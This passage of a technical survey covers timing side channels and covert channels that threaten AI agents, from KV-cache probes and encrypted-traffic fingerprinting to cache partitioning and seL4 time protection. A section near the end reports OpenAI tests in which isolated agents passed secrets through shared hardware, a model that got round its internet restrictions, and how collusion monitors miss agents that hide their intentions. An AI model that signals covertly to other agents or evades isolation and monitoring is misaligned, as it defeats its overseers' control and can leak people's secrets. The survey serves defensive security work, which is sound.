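Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the timing signal on a vLLM server that real people were using. He divided the average difference between fast and slow replies by the typical variation in reply times. This ratio was 0.78 under normal traffic and fell to 0.21 when he added two programs that sent requests continuously. Adding more programs did not clearly change the ratio further.

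This raises the number of measurements needed for a 2.3% error rate from about 26 to 360, according to the averaging calculation for processor attacks. Collecting 360 independent measurements of the same text would be very hard because each attempt changes the cache. Abu Bakar's preprint tests only a few machines, and he doesn't consider traffic a defence. Still, his result shows that measurements on a quiet server can greatly overstate the danger from this type of attack.

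Sun and Xiao's attack gets around the noise by measuring other requests that wait behind the probe (the request that tests for cached text). A server works in steps, and each step has room for a fixed number of tokens. When the probe reuses cached text, it takes up less room, so every request behind it moves forward.

Suppose each step has room for 2,048 tokens. The attacker sends a probe of 16 tokens that may be cached and 48 new ones, then a second request with 2,000 new tokens.

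- If the 16 tokens are in the cache, the server has 48 + 2,000 = 2,048 tokens to process. Both requests finish in one step.
- If they aren't, it has 2,064 tokens to process. The last 16 have to wait, and the second request finishes a step later.

A step took about 150 milliseconds on the researchers' server, so the attacker could easily see the difference. The probe's own response time hardly changed.

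On a busy server, other customers' requests also take up room, so the attacker sends a quick burst of small requests before and after the probe. The attacker then works out from when the responses arrive which requests finished in the same step.

Sun and Xiao measured success as the chance of answering "cached" when the text was in the cache, minus the chance of giving that answer when it wasn't. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They replayed recorded Azure traffic on one server at up to half its capacity. With texts of 256 tokens or more, a single attempt scored at least 0.98. For texts of 1,024 tokens under this load, guesses based on the probe's own response time scored at most 0.19, which agrees with Abu Bakar's finding about the direct signal. But the attack's higher scores mean that a busy server doesn't reliably protect its users.

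In a test with a document search system, the attack was right 85% of the time at half capacity when identifying which of four passages a user's question had retrieved. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The attacker had to know when the user asked the question. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be an attacker learning which of four security notices the agent had just read.

Large services are harder to attack. When four servers took turns handling requests, one attempt scored at most 0.11, because the probe usually reached the wrong server. When the service sent similar prompts to the same server to make better use of its caches, the score was between 0.60 and 0.71. The attacker also has to send many requests quickly, such as 51 within 76 milliseconds for a 1,024-token text.

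An attacker who tests many unlikely texts can get mostly false positives, even when the measurements are accurate. Sun and Xiao estimate that if one in 1,000 tested texts is in the cache, a positive result may be correct only 14% of the time. The attack works best when the attacker already suspects a few specific documents, and it doesn't recover unknown text.

### Separate caches and their price

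The simplest fix is to give each customer a separate cache. The server can add a salt, a value specific to the customer, to the first block's hash, so that identical prompts from different customers don't match in the cache. vLLM lets the operator set a salt for each request, so a reseller could send a different salt for each of its customers.

With separate caches, the server has to process common text again for each customer. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep many of the benefits of caching, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. However, *CachePrune* (2026) reports that ending sharing between users loses most of the efficiency gains. How much efficiency is lost probably depends on the traffic, since customers who all use the same application may send the same long instructions.

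An agent gains most from reusing its own text. The coding agent sends the growing conversation back to the model after every tool call, and a separate cache still covers all of that. If its prompts start with 4,096 tokens of standard instructions, Sun and Xiao's server takes about 300 milliseconds to process them. The agent would wait that long once at the start of a task, and again only if the instructions dropped out of the cache. This short delay is worth accepting to protect the source files.

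Some researchers want to keep sharing text that isn't sensitive, the approach taken in *CachePrune* and in SafeKV, a system from *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025). Abu Bakar cites results for one large model in which SafeKV reduced the added delay before the first token from 50.41% with separate caches to 11.74%. But sharing public text can still reveal private information, such as the fact that the agent in the earlier example is reading a public security notice.

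Gu and colleagues suggested delaying replies that use the cache so that they take as long as ordinary ones, which would still save the provider computing time. Sun and Xiao's attack defeats this because the requests behind the probe still finish sooner. Adding a random delay to every reply also works poorly. To reduce the attack's score to 0.1 on an idle server, the average delay had to be between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds, depending on the length of the text and how the attacker arranged the requests. An agent that calls the model 100 times would wait up to about eight minutes longer, so separate caches are a much better choice.

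### What encrypted packets reveal

Model services encrypt their connections with TLS, the standard method for websites. TLS hides the content of a message but not its length. An encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant:

encrypted size = original size + C.

If the server sends each token separately, the packet sizes reveal each token's length. Suppose C and the surrounding data add up to 100 bytes, and the reply starts with "The build failed". The tokens are 3, 6 and 7 bytes long, counting the spaces before "build" and "failed", so the observer sees packets of 103, 106 and 107 bytes.

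Many words have the same length, but few sequences of them make sense, so Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to find plausible sentences that fit the lengths. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%. The method relies on ordinary language being predictable, so it wouldn't recover a random deployment key.

The gaps between packets also leak information. Many servers use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them together. Several tokens arrive in quick succession when the guesses are right, so predictable text arrives faster. Carlini and Nasr showed that a network observer can use these timing differences to tell some prompts apart, as McDonald and Bar Or explain in *Whisper Leak* (2025).

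A server could prevent this leak by sending tokens at a constant rate. The rate would have to be slow enough for unpredictable text, so the user would lose most of the technique's speedup.

### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, tested whether packet sizes and timing reveal the topic of a question. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each version 100 times to 28 models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained programs to recognize the topic from the encrypted replies and tested the programs on 20 versions not used in training.

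The program's score reflects how many of the topic's conversations it finds and how many of its alarms are correct. A perfect program scores 100%, and a random one would score about 50% on this data. In the paper's results for individual models, the program scored above 98% on 12 of the 28, although the summary gives 17. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. For most models, packet sizes were much more informative than timing.

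About half of the recorded conversations concerned money laundering. An internet provider would see a far smaller share, so McDonald and Bar Or also estimated the results for one such conversation among 10,000 others. They projected that, for many models, the program could find 5% to 20% of these conversations without a false alarm.

This projection goes further than the data can support. A program that raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a true false alarm rate of about 1 in 3,900, which would produce two or three false alarms for every money laundering conversation in the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about the projection. Real conversations are more varied than single questions about one topic, but an observer who sees several messages from the same person may have an advantage that the experiment didn't test.

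The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI added protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied. The main results all predate these fixes, so they don't show how well the attack works on those services today.

### Recognizing an agent's work

An agent's traffic has a more distinctive pattern than the traffic from a single question. The coding agent sends a prompt, receives a command, runs it and sends back the result. If it runs a 40-second build, the connection to the model server may be idle for 40 seconds before a large upload containing the build log.

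*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes an attack that uses patterns in encrypted traffic to identify which agent someone is using and what the agent is doing. The attack then combines a person's agent use over time to infer private characteristics. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports the attack's score for identifying agents as 0.866, where 1 would be perfect.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic from teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including coding, fixing bugs and reviewing contracts. A program identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. It could still recognize tasks from only one agent's connection. In separate tests with single prompts, the researchers identified with 97.7% accuracy which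 of ten models had answered.

The test conditions favoured the observer. Every agent ran the same small model on the researchers' own server, where they recorded the traffic without the delays of a real network. The program also only had to choose among the ten kinds of task in its training data. In practice, an observer would see many other activities and would have to retrain the program as agents and services changed. *Detecting Shadow AI*, which is about finding unauthorized agents in companies, lists similar drawbacks for companies monitoring their own networks this way.

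An observer can often identify a tool from its network address, without analyzing packet sizes, as when the coding agent connects straight to a package registry. Pouryousef and colleagues removed addresses from their data, so their accuracy comes from the traffic pattern alone. The customer should therefore assume that an internet provider can tell when the agent is fixing bugs or downloading packages, though these studies don't show that the provider can read the source files.

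### Hiding the pattern

McDonald and Bar Or tested three ways to disguise streamed replies. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini, which was among the hardest models to protect. They simulated the last two methods on recorded traffic.

| Protection | Attack's score before | Attack's score after | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
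| Send tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Add fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much data |

OpenAI and Microsoft chose the first method. McDonald and Bar Or think it probably reduces the risk to an impractical level for now, even though the attack's score remains high. Grouping worked much better for most of the other models in their simulation. But grouping isn't dependable on its own, since the attack still scored 84% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already sent almost 18 tokens at a time.

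People like to see a reply appear as the model writes it, but an agent usually can't act on a command until it is complete, so the coding agent's developer can turn off streaming with little downside. The observer then sees only the total size and duration of each reply instead of the length of every token. This should make the wording much harder to reconstruct, but the sequence of calls and pauses may still reveal the kind of task.

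Padding can hide more of the size. If the server pads every reply to a multiple of 4 kB, replies of 1.1 kB and 3.7 kB both become 4 kB. The agent can pad its requests in the same way.

Hiding the pauses as well requires a connection that always sends data at the same rate, using meaningless data when the agent is idle. At 10 kB per second, this would use 288 MB in an eight-hour day, but a 100 kB prompt would take ten seconds to send. At 1 MB per second, the prompt would take a tenth of a second, but the connection would use 28.8 GB per day. Few customers would accept this overhead to hide the fact that their agent is fixing bugs, but a company working on a secret product might.

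## Covert channels between isolated programs

In a covert channel, a program that holds a secret deliberately tries to send it out, whereas programs usually leak secrets through processors and model servers by accident. For example, a hijacked coding agent might try to send a secret to an attacker's virtual machine on the same computer.

### What changes when the sender helps

The attacker no longer has to trick a victim or wait for it to use the secret. In the earlier cache attack example, the broker had to sign thousands of requests before a co-tenant could learn the key. A cooperating sender needs to read the secret only once and can then repeat the signal as often as necessary.

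The sender can also repeat bits so that the receiver can correct errors. Suppose the receiver misreads one signal in ten. If the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, the error rate falls to 2.8%. If the sender transmits every bit five times, it falls to 0.9%. This makes the channel three or five times slower, but better codes achieve the same reliability with fewer extra bits.

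The sender can also choose what to send. A hijacked agent can search 100 megabytes of source files for a password and transmit only that. It can also summarize a long document, which language models do well, so even a slow channel may carry the most valuable part of a large collection.

To use a covert channel, the attacker needs to control a program inside the isolated environment. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a typical case with two malicious programs. One has access to the secret and sends it through the channel, and the other reconstructs it outside the isolated environment. The attacker doesn't need the receiving program if the signal is simple enough to interpret directly. An agent that reads strangers' text and runs generated code gives the attacker an unusually easy way to supply the sending program.

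Even a cooperating sender can transmit only what it can read. If the credential broker holds the deployment key, the hijacked code runner has to extract the key through a side channel before sending it. The code runner can send the source files immediately because they are already in its sandbox.

### Storage and timing channels

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), usually called the Orange Book, defined a covert channel as any channel that a process can use to transfer information against the system's security policy. This is broader than Lampson's definition, which covered only channels not intended for communication.

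The Orange Book divides covert channels into two types. In a storage channel, one process changes a stored value, directly or indirectly, and another process reads it. Lampson's file lock is a storage channel because the receiver checks whether the file is locked. In a timing channel, the sender varies its use of a shared resource, and the receiver detects a change in how long its own requests take.

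A stored value usually stays until something changes it, so the receiver doesn't need a clock. Developers can search for storage channels by listing every value that one process can affect and another can read, including indirect ones such as the amount of free disk space. They can often close a channel by giving each process its own copy of the value or always returning the same answer.

Timing channels are harder to find this way, because the receiver may only need to do ordinary work and measure how long it takes. The boundary between the types isn't sharp. A processor cache stores data, but a program normally detects another program's effect on it only by timing its own reads, so people usually classify it as a timing channel.

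The Orange Book graded systems from D (lowest) to A1 (highest). It required developers to search for storage channels from class B2 upwards and for timing channels from B3. This order fits Lipner's earlier view that storage channels are easy to close and timing channels are not.

### How much a noisy channel can carry

Suppose the sender uses one signal for 0 and another for 1, and sends r signals per second. The receiver misreads each signal with probability p, independently of the others. The channel's capacity in bits per second is

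C = r(1 − H(p)),

where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p), the binary entropy, measures how many bits of information the noise destroys in each signal. If the receiver never makes a mistake, H(p) is 0 and every signal carries a full bit. If p is 0.5, the receiver does no better than guessing, so H(p) is 1 and the capacity is zero.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that suitable codes can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any rate below the channel's capacity, C, and that no code can do this above C. A 1993 US government guide, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, refers evaluators to information theory for estimating the bandwidth of covert channels.

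Take a channel with 10 signals per second, of which the receiver misreads 10%:

H(0.1) = 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469

C = 10 × (1 − 0.469) = 5.3 bits per second.

At this rate, a 256-bit key takes about 48 seconds to send. The weights of a large language model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, might take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, which would take about 48,000 years to send.

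The next table keeps the 10 signals per second and varies the noise.

| Signals misread | Capacity (bits/s) | 256-bit key | 100 MB of source files | 1 TB of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 26 seconds | 2.5 years | 25,000 years |
| 10% | 5.3 | 48 seconds | 4.8 years | 48,000 years |
| 40% | 0.29 | 15 minutes | 87 years | 870,000 years |
| 49% | 0.0029 | 25 hours | 8,800 years | 88 million years |

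In the last row, the receiver does barely better than guessing, yet the key still leaks in about a day. Noise therefore does little to protect a key unless it removes nearly all of the signal.

Real channels can carry more or less data than the formula gives. If the receiver can distinguish four levels of activity instead of two, each signal can carry up to two bits. But if the operating system pauses one of the programs, the receiver misses some signals or counts extra ones, which shifts every later bit out of position. Ordinary error-correcting codes don't repair this kind of mistake.

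### What a rate limit can protect

A channel with a capacity of C bits per second can reliably carry at most C × T bits in T seconds. Whether limiting C protects a secret therefore depends mostly on the secret's size and how long the agent runs.

Model weights are the easiest to protect this way. To send a terabyte within a year, an attacker needs about 250,000 bits per second. A thousand hijacked agents, each sending a different part at 5.3 bits per second, would need 48 years, or 12 years if the weights were compressed to a quarter of their size.

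A key is small enough to leak through even a very slow channel. Suppose the coding agent can read a 256-bit key for an eight-hour working day, and the customer wants at least 128 of those bits to remain unknown. The total capacity of all covert channels must then stay below 128 / 28,800 = 0.0044 bits per second, or about one bit every four minutes. Keeping the key in the broker is much easier than enforcing that limit.

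At 5.3 bits per second, an agent would need years to copy a whole collection of source files, but it could send a 1,000-character function, such as a secret pricing formula, in 25 minutes. A rate limit therefore protects the collection as a whole, but not short passages within it.

### The Orange Book's thresholds

The Department of Defense had to decide how fast a covert channel could be before it made a system insecure. It didn't require developers to remove every channel, because methods that push the bandwidth below a certain rate often slow the system down for legitimate users. The Orange Book gives three figures:

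- Above 100 bits per second, a channel's bandwidth is high. Many computer terminals ran at about this speed, and the Department of Defense thought it inappropriate to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device normally displayed it.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings. Such channels are often so deeply built into a system that removing them could be very expensive.
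- Above 1 bit in 10 seconds, the system should be able to record use of the channel wherever possible. Administrators can then detect a serious leak and respond to it, even if removing the channel would make the system too slow.

These figures make more sense for documents than for keys. At 1 bit per second, a 3,000-character page takes 6 hours and 40 minutes to leak, so a thick classified file would take months. But the 256-bit key leaks in 43 minutes even at the much lower rate at which auditing should begin.

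The comparison with terminals is also out of date. A home internet connection can now carry 100 million bits per second, but a covert channel slower than that can still do harm. A limit based on the secret's size and the length of the agent's session would stay useful longer than one based on common hardware.

The thresholds also apply to each channel separately. A machine with 20 channels of 0.9 bits per second each could leak up to 18 bits per second if a sender used them all at once, although every channel would count as acceptable in most settings. The customer should therefore add up the rates of all the channels that an agent, or a group of agents working together, could use.

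### Rates between cloud virtual machines

Researchers have built much faster channels than the one in the worked example. In *Hello from the Other Side* (2017), Maurice, Weber and colleagues sent data between two virtual machines on Amazon's EC2 cloud service through a shared processor cache. The channel was fast enough for an SSH remote login, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026).

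Maurice and colleagues reported a rate of over 45 kilobytes per second with no remaining errors, even when other programs kept the machine busy. That is about 3,600 times the Orange Book's threshold for a high rate. At that speed, sending the deployment key would take less than a millisecond, the 100 megabytes of source files 37 minutes, and a terabyte of model weights about eight and a half months.

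The result weakens the case for relying on the channel's slowness to protect weights. Stealing the weights would take thousands of years only if something holds the channel to a few bits per second. If it took eight months, both virtual machines would still have to stay on the same computer and keep up unusual activity throughout, but those practical obstacles are much less certain protection than a 48,000-year wait.

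The researchers controlled both virtual machines, and cloud hardware has changed since 2017, so an attacker today may not reach the same rate. But defenders can't treat a measured rate as an upper limit, because it only shows what one team achieved with one method. Maurice and colleagues' channel was about 1,000 times faster than earlier channels demonstrated on EC2. Cloudflare's defence against Spectre had a similar problem when a new attack was 360 times faster than an older one.

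### Computers without a network

An air-gapped computer has no network connection to less trusted machines, so data can't be uploaded by the ordinary routes. But the computer still gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves. If an attacker infects it with malware, the malware can vary one of these to send data to a nearby device.

Reported rates vary widely between methods. *BitWhisper* (Guri, Monitz and colleagues, 2015) used heat to send 1 to 8 bits per hour between neighbouring computers. *On Covert Acoustical Mesh Networks in Air* (Hanspach and Goetz, 2013) reached about 20 bits per second over nearly 20 metres with barely audible sound. *AirHopper* (Guri, Kedma and colleagues, 2014) sent 13 to 60 bytes per second to a mobile phone by radio. *LED-it-GO* (Guri and colleagues, 2017) used a computer's drive indicator light to send up to 4,000 bits per second to a light sensor.

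| Signal | Highest of these rates | 256-bit key | 1 TB of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | 114 million years |
| Sound | 20 bits/s | 13 seconds | 13,000 years |
| Radio | 480 bits/s | 0.5 seconds | 530 years |
| Light | 4,000 bits/s | 0.06 seconds | 63 years |

In all of these demonstrations, the researchers had to install software on the sending computer and place a suitable receiver nearby, with a line of sight to the indicator in the case of the light sensor. A distant attacker has neither the software nor the receiver in place, so an air gap is still a strong defence against remote theft. It protects model weights particularly well, since even the fastest of these channels would take decades to copy them.

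A key on an air-gapped machine is less secure if an attacker can get close, so the owner has to control who and what enters the room, including phones, and how software reaches the machine. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, got into isolated industrial computers and could spread on infected USB drives.

### Agents that signal to each other

AI agents can now operate covert channels, at least with help. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents in separate virtual machines had exchanged test secrets through shared hardware when the company asked them to.

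According to Tom's Hardware, in most of these tests OpenAI pointed the agents to the channel or told them how to communicate over it. The agents also had the infrastructure's source code and documentation of possible weaknesses. Most of the channels were slow and hard for the models to use. OpenAI ran the tests on isolated copies of its research systems, with some of its most capable models, including one it had not yet released.

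The results therefore don't show that agents would communicate this way on their own initiative, or that they would usually find a channel without hints. But the agents' reliance on hints matters less for prompt injection, because an attacker can put the same hints in the text that hijacks an agent, or supply a finished program for it to run. The agent would need only enough skill to follow the instructions.

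OpenAI responded by adding monitoring checks for models trying to collaborate, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports. It also fixed and disclosed the separate virtual machine flaws that its agents had found. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said it had reserved substantial computing power for continuous attacks on its own defences. The results now help it decide whether training and evaluation can go ahead safely. By November, OpenAI was regularly having its strongest models try to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

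Training without live internet access also limits the harm from a covert channel, because two agents that exchange a secret still need a way to get it to an outsider. But Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026, in Spanish) reports that OpenAI keeps some outside connections to run and monitor its experiments, and that external evaluators have not verified all of the fixes.

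Monitoring agents for signs of collaboration can catch channels that network monitoring misses, because a channel through shared hardware produces no network traffic. A monitor can notice when an agent discusses its plan or writes a program to carry it out, but it works less well if the agent doesn't reveal what it is doing. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem when it says that models are easier to monitor if they state their intentions in their reasoning. On a rented machine, the customer also can't inspect a co-tenant's program, so they may see only the sending half of the channel.

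The response also has to be fast. When one of OpenAI's models got around its internet restrictions in September, the alert came quickly but the automatic shutdown failed. According to Diario TI, someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later. In that time, the channel in the worked example could carry about 6 kilobytes, enough for 186 deployment keys.

Covert channels also affect how a customer can divide work between agents. Suppose one agent reads the source files but has no network access, while another browses the web but has no access to the files. Neither can leak the files alone. If an attacker hijacks both and they run on the same machine, the first agent can send the files through a covert channel to the second, which can upload them. At 5.3 bits per second, sending a 16-character password between them would take 24 seconds.

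## Partitioning, flushing, fixed timing and separate machines as defences

A program leaks a secret through timing if its work depends on the secret, that work changes the speed of something other programs use, and one of those programs can measure the change. Each defence tries to remove one of these conditions. Ending the sharing of that resource prevents even a hijacked agent from deliberately signalling through it. Rewriting the leaking program protects the secret only if the program's developers want to keep it.

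### Dividing a shared cache

Programs on different cores usually share the last-level cache. An operating system can divide this cache between programs by choosing which memory pages each one gets, a method called page colouring. A cache consists of sets, each with room for a fixed number of blocks, and part of a block's physical address determines its set. Some of those address bits belong to the page number, so the kernel's choice of page determines which sets the page's data can occupy. Pages that use the same sets have the same colour. Two programs whose pages have no colour in common can't push each other's data out of the cache.

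For a cache of size S with w blocks per set and pages of size P,

number of colours = S / (w × P).

In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) tested the method on an Intel processor with a 256 KiB second-level cache and eight blocks per set. With 4 KiB pages, that cache has 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours. The first-level data cache also has eight blocks per set but is only 32 KiB, so it has one colour and colouring can't divide it.

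In one experiment, a spy program on another core monitored cache activity while the encryption program GnuPG decrypted a file. GnuPG's code squared a number for every bit of the key and did an extra multiplication if the bit was 1, so the gaps between squarings revealed the key. After the researchers gave the two programs different cache colours, the spy program detected none of GnuPG's cache activity.

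Colouring slows programs slightly because each one gets less cache. With half the cache, most programs in the Splash-2 benchmark slowed down by less than 2% on the Intel machine. With three quarters, the slowdown stayed below 3.5%. Programs with different colours also can't share one physical copy of a library, so they need more memory.

Intel's Cache Allocation Technology divides the last-level cache in hardware instead. Neither method divides the connection between the cores and memory, so one program can still slow another by using a lot of memory bandwidth. Ge and colleagues knew of no practical side-channel attack that used bandwidth alone, but cooperating programs can use bandwidth as a covert channel. Intel's bandwidth limits are too approximate to prevent this.

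### Hyperthreads and dedicated hosts

Many processors use hyperthreading to run two programs at once on each core. The programs share the core's small caches, TLB and branch predictor at the same time, so the kernel cannot clear them between one program's use and the other's. Ge and colleagues therefore assume that the operator turns hyperthreading off or gives all of a core's threads to the same virtual machine.

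Linux offers core scheduling for the same purpose. An administrator groups programs that are trusted to share a core, and the kernel never runs members of different groups on one core at the same time. If a group has only one program ready to run, the core's other hardware thread stays idle. The slowdown therefore depends on whether a group has enough work to fill both threads. Groups on different cores still share the last-level cache, and one group can leave traces in a core for the next group that runs there.

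A dedicated host is a physical machine that a cloud provider rents to a single customer, so no other customer shares its caches, predictors or memory bus. It doesn't hide the agent's network traffic or separate the agent's requests from others on a shared model server. The customer's own programs can still signal to each other.

The main drawback of separate machines is that customers pay for unused capacity. If the coding agent needs 4 cores and the machine has 64, the customer pays for 16 times what the agent uses. Ge and colleagues ruled this out as a general solution for public clouds, whose business depends on keeping machines full. Separate machines make more sense for a customer with enough agents to fill one, provided all the agents can have access to the same data.

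### Clearing what a program leaves behind

When two programs take turns on a core, the kernel can flush (clear) the core's caches, TLB and branch predictor at each switch. Flushing removes the traces that the next program would otherwise measure, but it can't protect a cache that both programs use at the same time.

On the Intel machine, flushing the first-level caches took up to 27 microseconds, including the time the next program spent refilling them. Flushing every level took 520 microseconds. If the kernel switches every 10 milliseconds, that is 0.3% of the processor's time for the small caches and 5.2% for all of them. Flushing the small caches and dividing the large ones therefore takes less time than flushing them all.

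Flushing a cache can create a new leak, because the processor has to write changed data back to memory before clearing it. A program that has changed a lot of data makes the flush take longer, and the next program can detect the delay. On an Arm processor, Ge and colleagues measured 1.4 bits per signal through this channel. The kernel can close the channel by always waiting as long as the slowest possible flush takes.

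### Time protection in seL4

seL4 is a small kernel with machine-checked proofs that its code follows its specification and that isolated programs can't leak data through storage channels. Ge and colleagues added what they call time protection, which extends this isolation to timing. It separates domains, which are groups of programs that the system's designer wants to keep apart.

When the system starts, its first program divides the memory into differently coloured pools, one for each domain. It then puts a separate copy of the kernel in each pool. At the end of a domain's turn, the kernel does the following:

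1. It blocks interrupts from the old domain's devices, so that they can't disturb the next domain.
2. It switches to the new domain's copy of the kernel and allows that domain's interrupts.
3. It flushes the caches, TLB and branch predictor inside the core.
4. It reads the small amount of data that all the kernel copies still share, so that this data is in the cache whatever the old domain did.
5. It waits until a fixed time has passed since the timer ended the old domain's turn.
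6. It sets the timer again and starts the new domain.

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the waiting time must cover both the flush and any delay that occurs when the timer goes off while the kernel is busy with something else.

Separate copies of the kernel are necessary because programs can signal through shared kernel code. In a test with a shared kernel, the sender signalled by making one of three system calls or doing nothing. The receiver filled the part of the cache that the kernel uses for those calls with its own data, then counted how much of that data the kernel had pushed out. This channel carried 395 bits per second, even though the two programs' own memory had different colours.

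The next table shows other leaks on the Intel machine, in thousandths of a bit per signal. The last column gives the highest value that measurement noise alone would likely produce.

| Shared part | Without protection | With time protection | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Record of jump destinations | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
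| Record of past branches | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The second-level cache still leaked. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the prefetcher, which loads data that a program is likely to need. Turning the prefetcher off reduced the leak from 50.5 to 6.4, close to that test's noise limit of 4.1.

The threshold for calling a channel closed or negligible, one thousandth of a bit per signal, may be too high when the secret is a key. With separate kernel copies, the system-call channel still carried 0.6 thousandths of a bit per signal, above the noise limit of 0.1 thousandths. At 500 signals per second, that is 0.3 bits per second, enough in principle to send the 256-bit deployment key in about 14 minutes.

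To measure the total slowdown, the researchers ran benchmark programs on the same core as an attacker. The benchmark and the attacker each had half the cache, and the core switched between them every 10 milliseconds. On Intel, one program slowed by 5.5% and another by 0.1%. On Arm, one program ran 2% faster than without protection because the attacker could no longer push the program's data out of the cache.

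### Hardware that the kernel needs

Time protection works only if the kernel can clear everything it can't divide. Sison (2026) reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the Intel and Arm machines in this research lacked instructions to clear many parts of the core, and that some of those parts couldn't be turned off either.

Researchers have added a suitable instruction, fence.t, to open-source RISC-V processors. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) found that the processor had to reset the rest of its hidden state as well as mark the cache's contents as invalid. The full reset took about 320 cycles, or 0.03% of a 1 GHz processor's time at 1,000 switches per second.

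Other effects add to that figure. Wistoff and Schneider (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, measured an overall slowdown of about 2% on a simple core. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, adapted the method to a faster core that reorders instructions, and reported full protection with a 1.0% slowdown. This suggests that processor makers could provide the feature with little loss of speed, but it doesn't help a customer who rents an Intel or AMD machine today.

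### How far the proofs reach

Measurements can miss a leak, so the seL4 researchers also want to prove that none exists. *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by OSes* gives such a proof for a general model of an operating system, but not for seL4 itself.

In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) recorded every address that the kernel might touch during a domain's turn. They couldn't describe the exact order in which a program uses memory, because processors reorder instructions in ways that manufacturers don't document. If all the recorded addresses stay within the domain's own share of the cache, the proof holds for every possible order.

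The result applies to any kernel whose specification tracks these addresses correctly, provided the hardware can clear its hidden state and wait for a fixed time. It also assumes that the system has a single core without hyperthreads and that domains never communicate.

Work on the proof uncovered a flaw that testing had missed. Step 4 of the switch reads shared data into the cache to put it in a known state. Buckley and colleagues concluded that no series of ordinary reads can guarantee that state unless one knows the cache's exact rule for discarding data. They now think the kernel can avoid the problem by always using this data in the same order.

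The proof doesn't yet cover seL4's C code. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026), a September talk, reports that tracking the addresses had broken existing proofs in more than 685 places, not counting those the team had already repaired. According to the talk's abstract (seL4 Summit, 2026), a new approach has removed the main cause of the breakage.

The ban on communication is a bigger obstacle for agents, because the coding agent's code runner has to send results to the controlling program. Even a one-way message can leak information back to the sender. If sending takes longer when the receiver's data isn't in the cache, the sender learns what the receiver has been doing. Sison's group has tested ways to prevent this in seL4 but has not yet proved that they work.

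### Constant-time code

Buckley and colleagues don't hold the operating system responsible for a program whose own running time depends on its secret. The program's developer has to prevent that with constant-time code, which follows these rules:

- A secret never decides which instructions run next.
- A secret never decides which memory address the program uses.
- The program doesn't use secrets in instructions whose duration depends on their values, as division does on some processors.

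To follow the first rule, GnuPG's calculation would multiply after every squaring, then keep or discard the result without branching. For a 256-bit number with equally many ones and zeros, this constant-time version does a third more work, because it needs 256 squarings and 256 multiplications instead of 256 and 128. Fixing the comparison of a submitted key with the real one takes less extra work, because the program only has to check all 32 bytes instead of stopping at the first mismatch.

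Constant-time code stops attackers from learning a key by observing the victim's normal work, even if they share its cache. It doesn't stop Spectre from reading the key out of memory, and a hijacked agent won't follow constant-time rules. A compiler can also reintroduce a secret-dependent branch during optimization, so developers need to check the compiled program.

### Coarse clocks and noise

Adding noise or removing a program's precise clock makes a leak harder to measure, but an attacker can repeat the measurement or get the time from another computer. Schwarzl and colleagues conclude from their attack on Cloudflare that a program allowed to connect to outside computers can always get the time.

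Ge and colleagues mention two experimental systems that go further. Determinator gives programs only a virtual time, and StopWatch runs three copies of a system. StopWatch releases each visible event at the median of the three copies' times, so a neighbour who disturbs one copy has little effect. It protects well but slows the system heavily, partly because each result takes three machines' worth of work.

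A coarse clock gives no guarantee about how much leaks, because the next attacker may have a better way to amplify the signal.

### Limiting the number of response times

A server can guarantee a limit on how much it leaks through timing by choosing its response times from a short list. If the list has k times, an observer can distinguish at most k cases per response, so each response leaks at most log₂ k bits through timing, and n responses leak at most n log₂ k bits.

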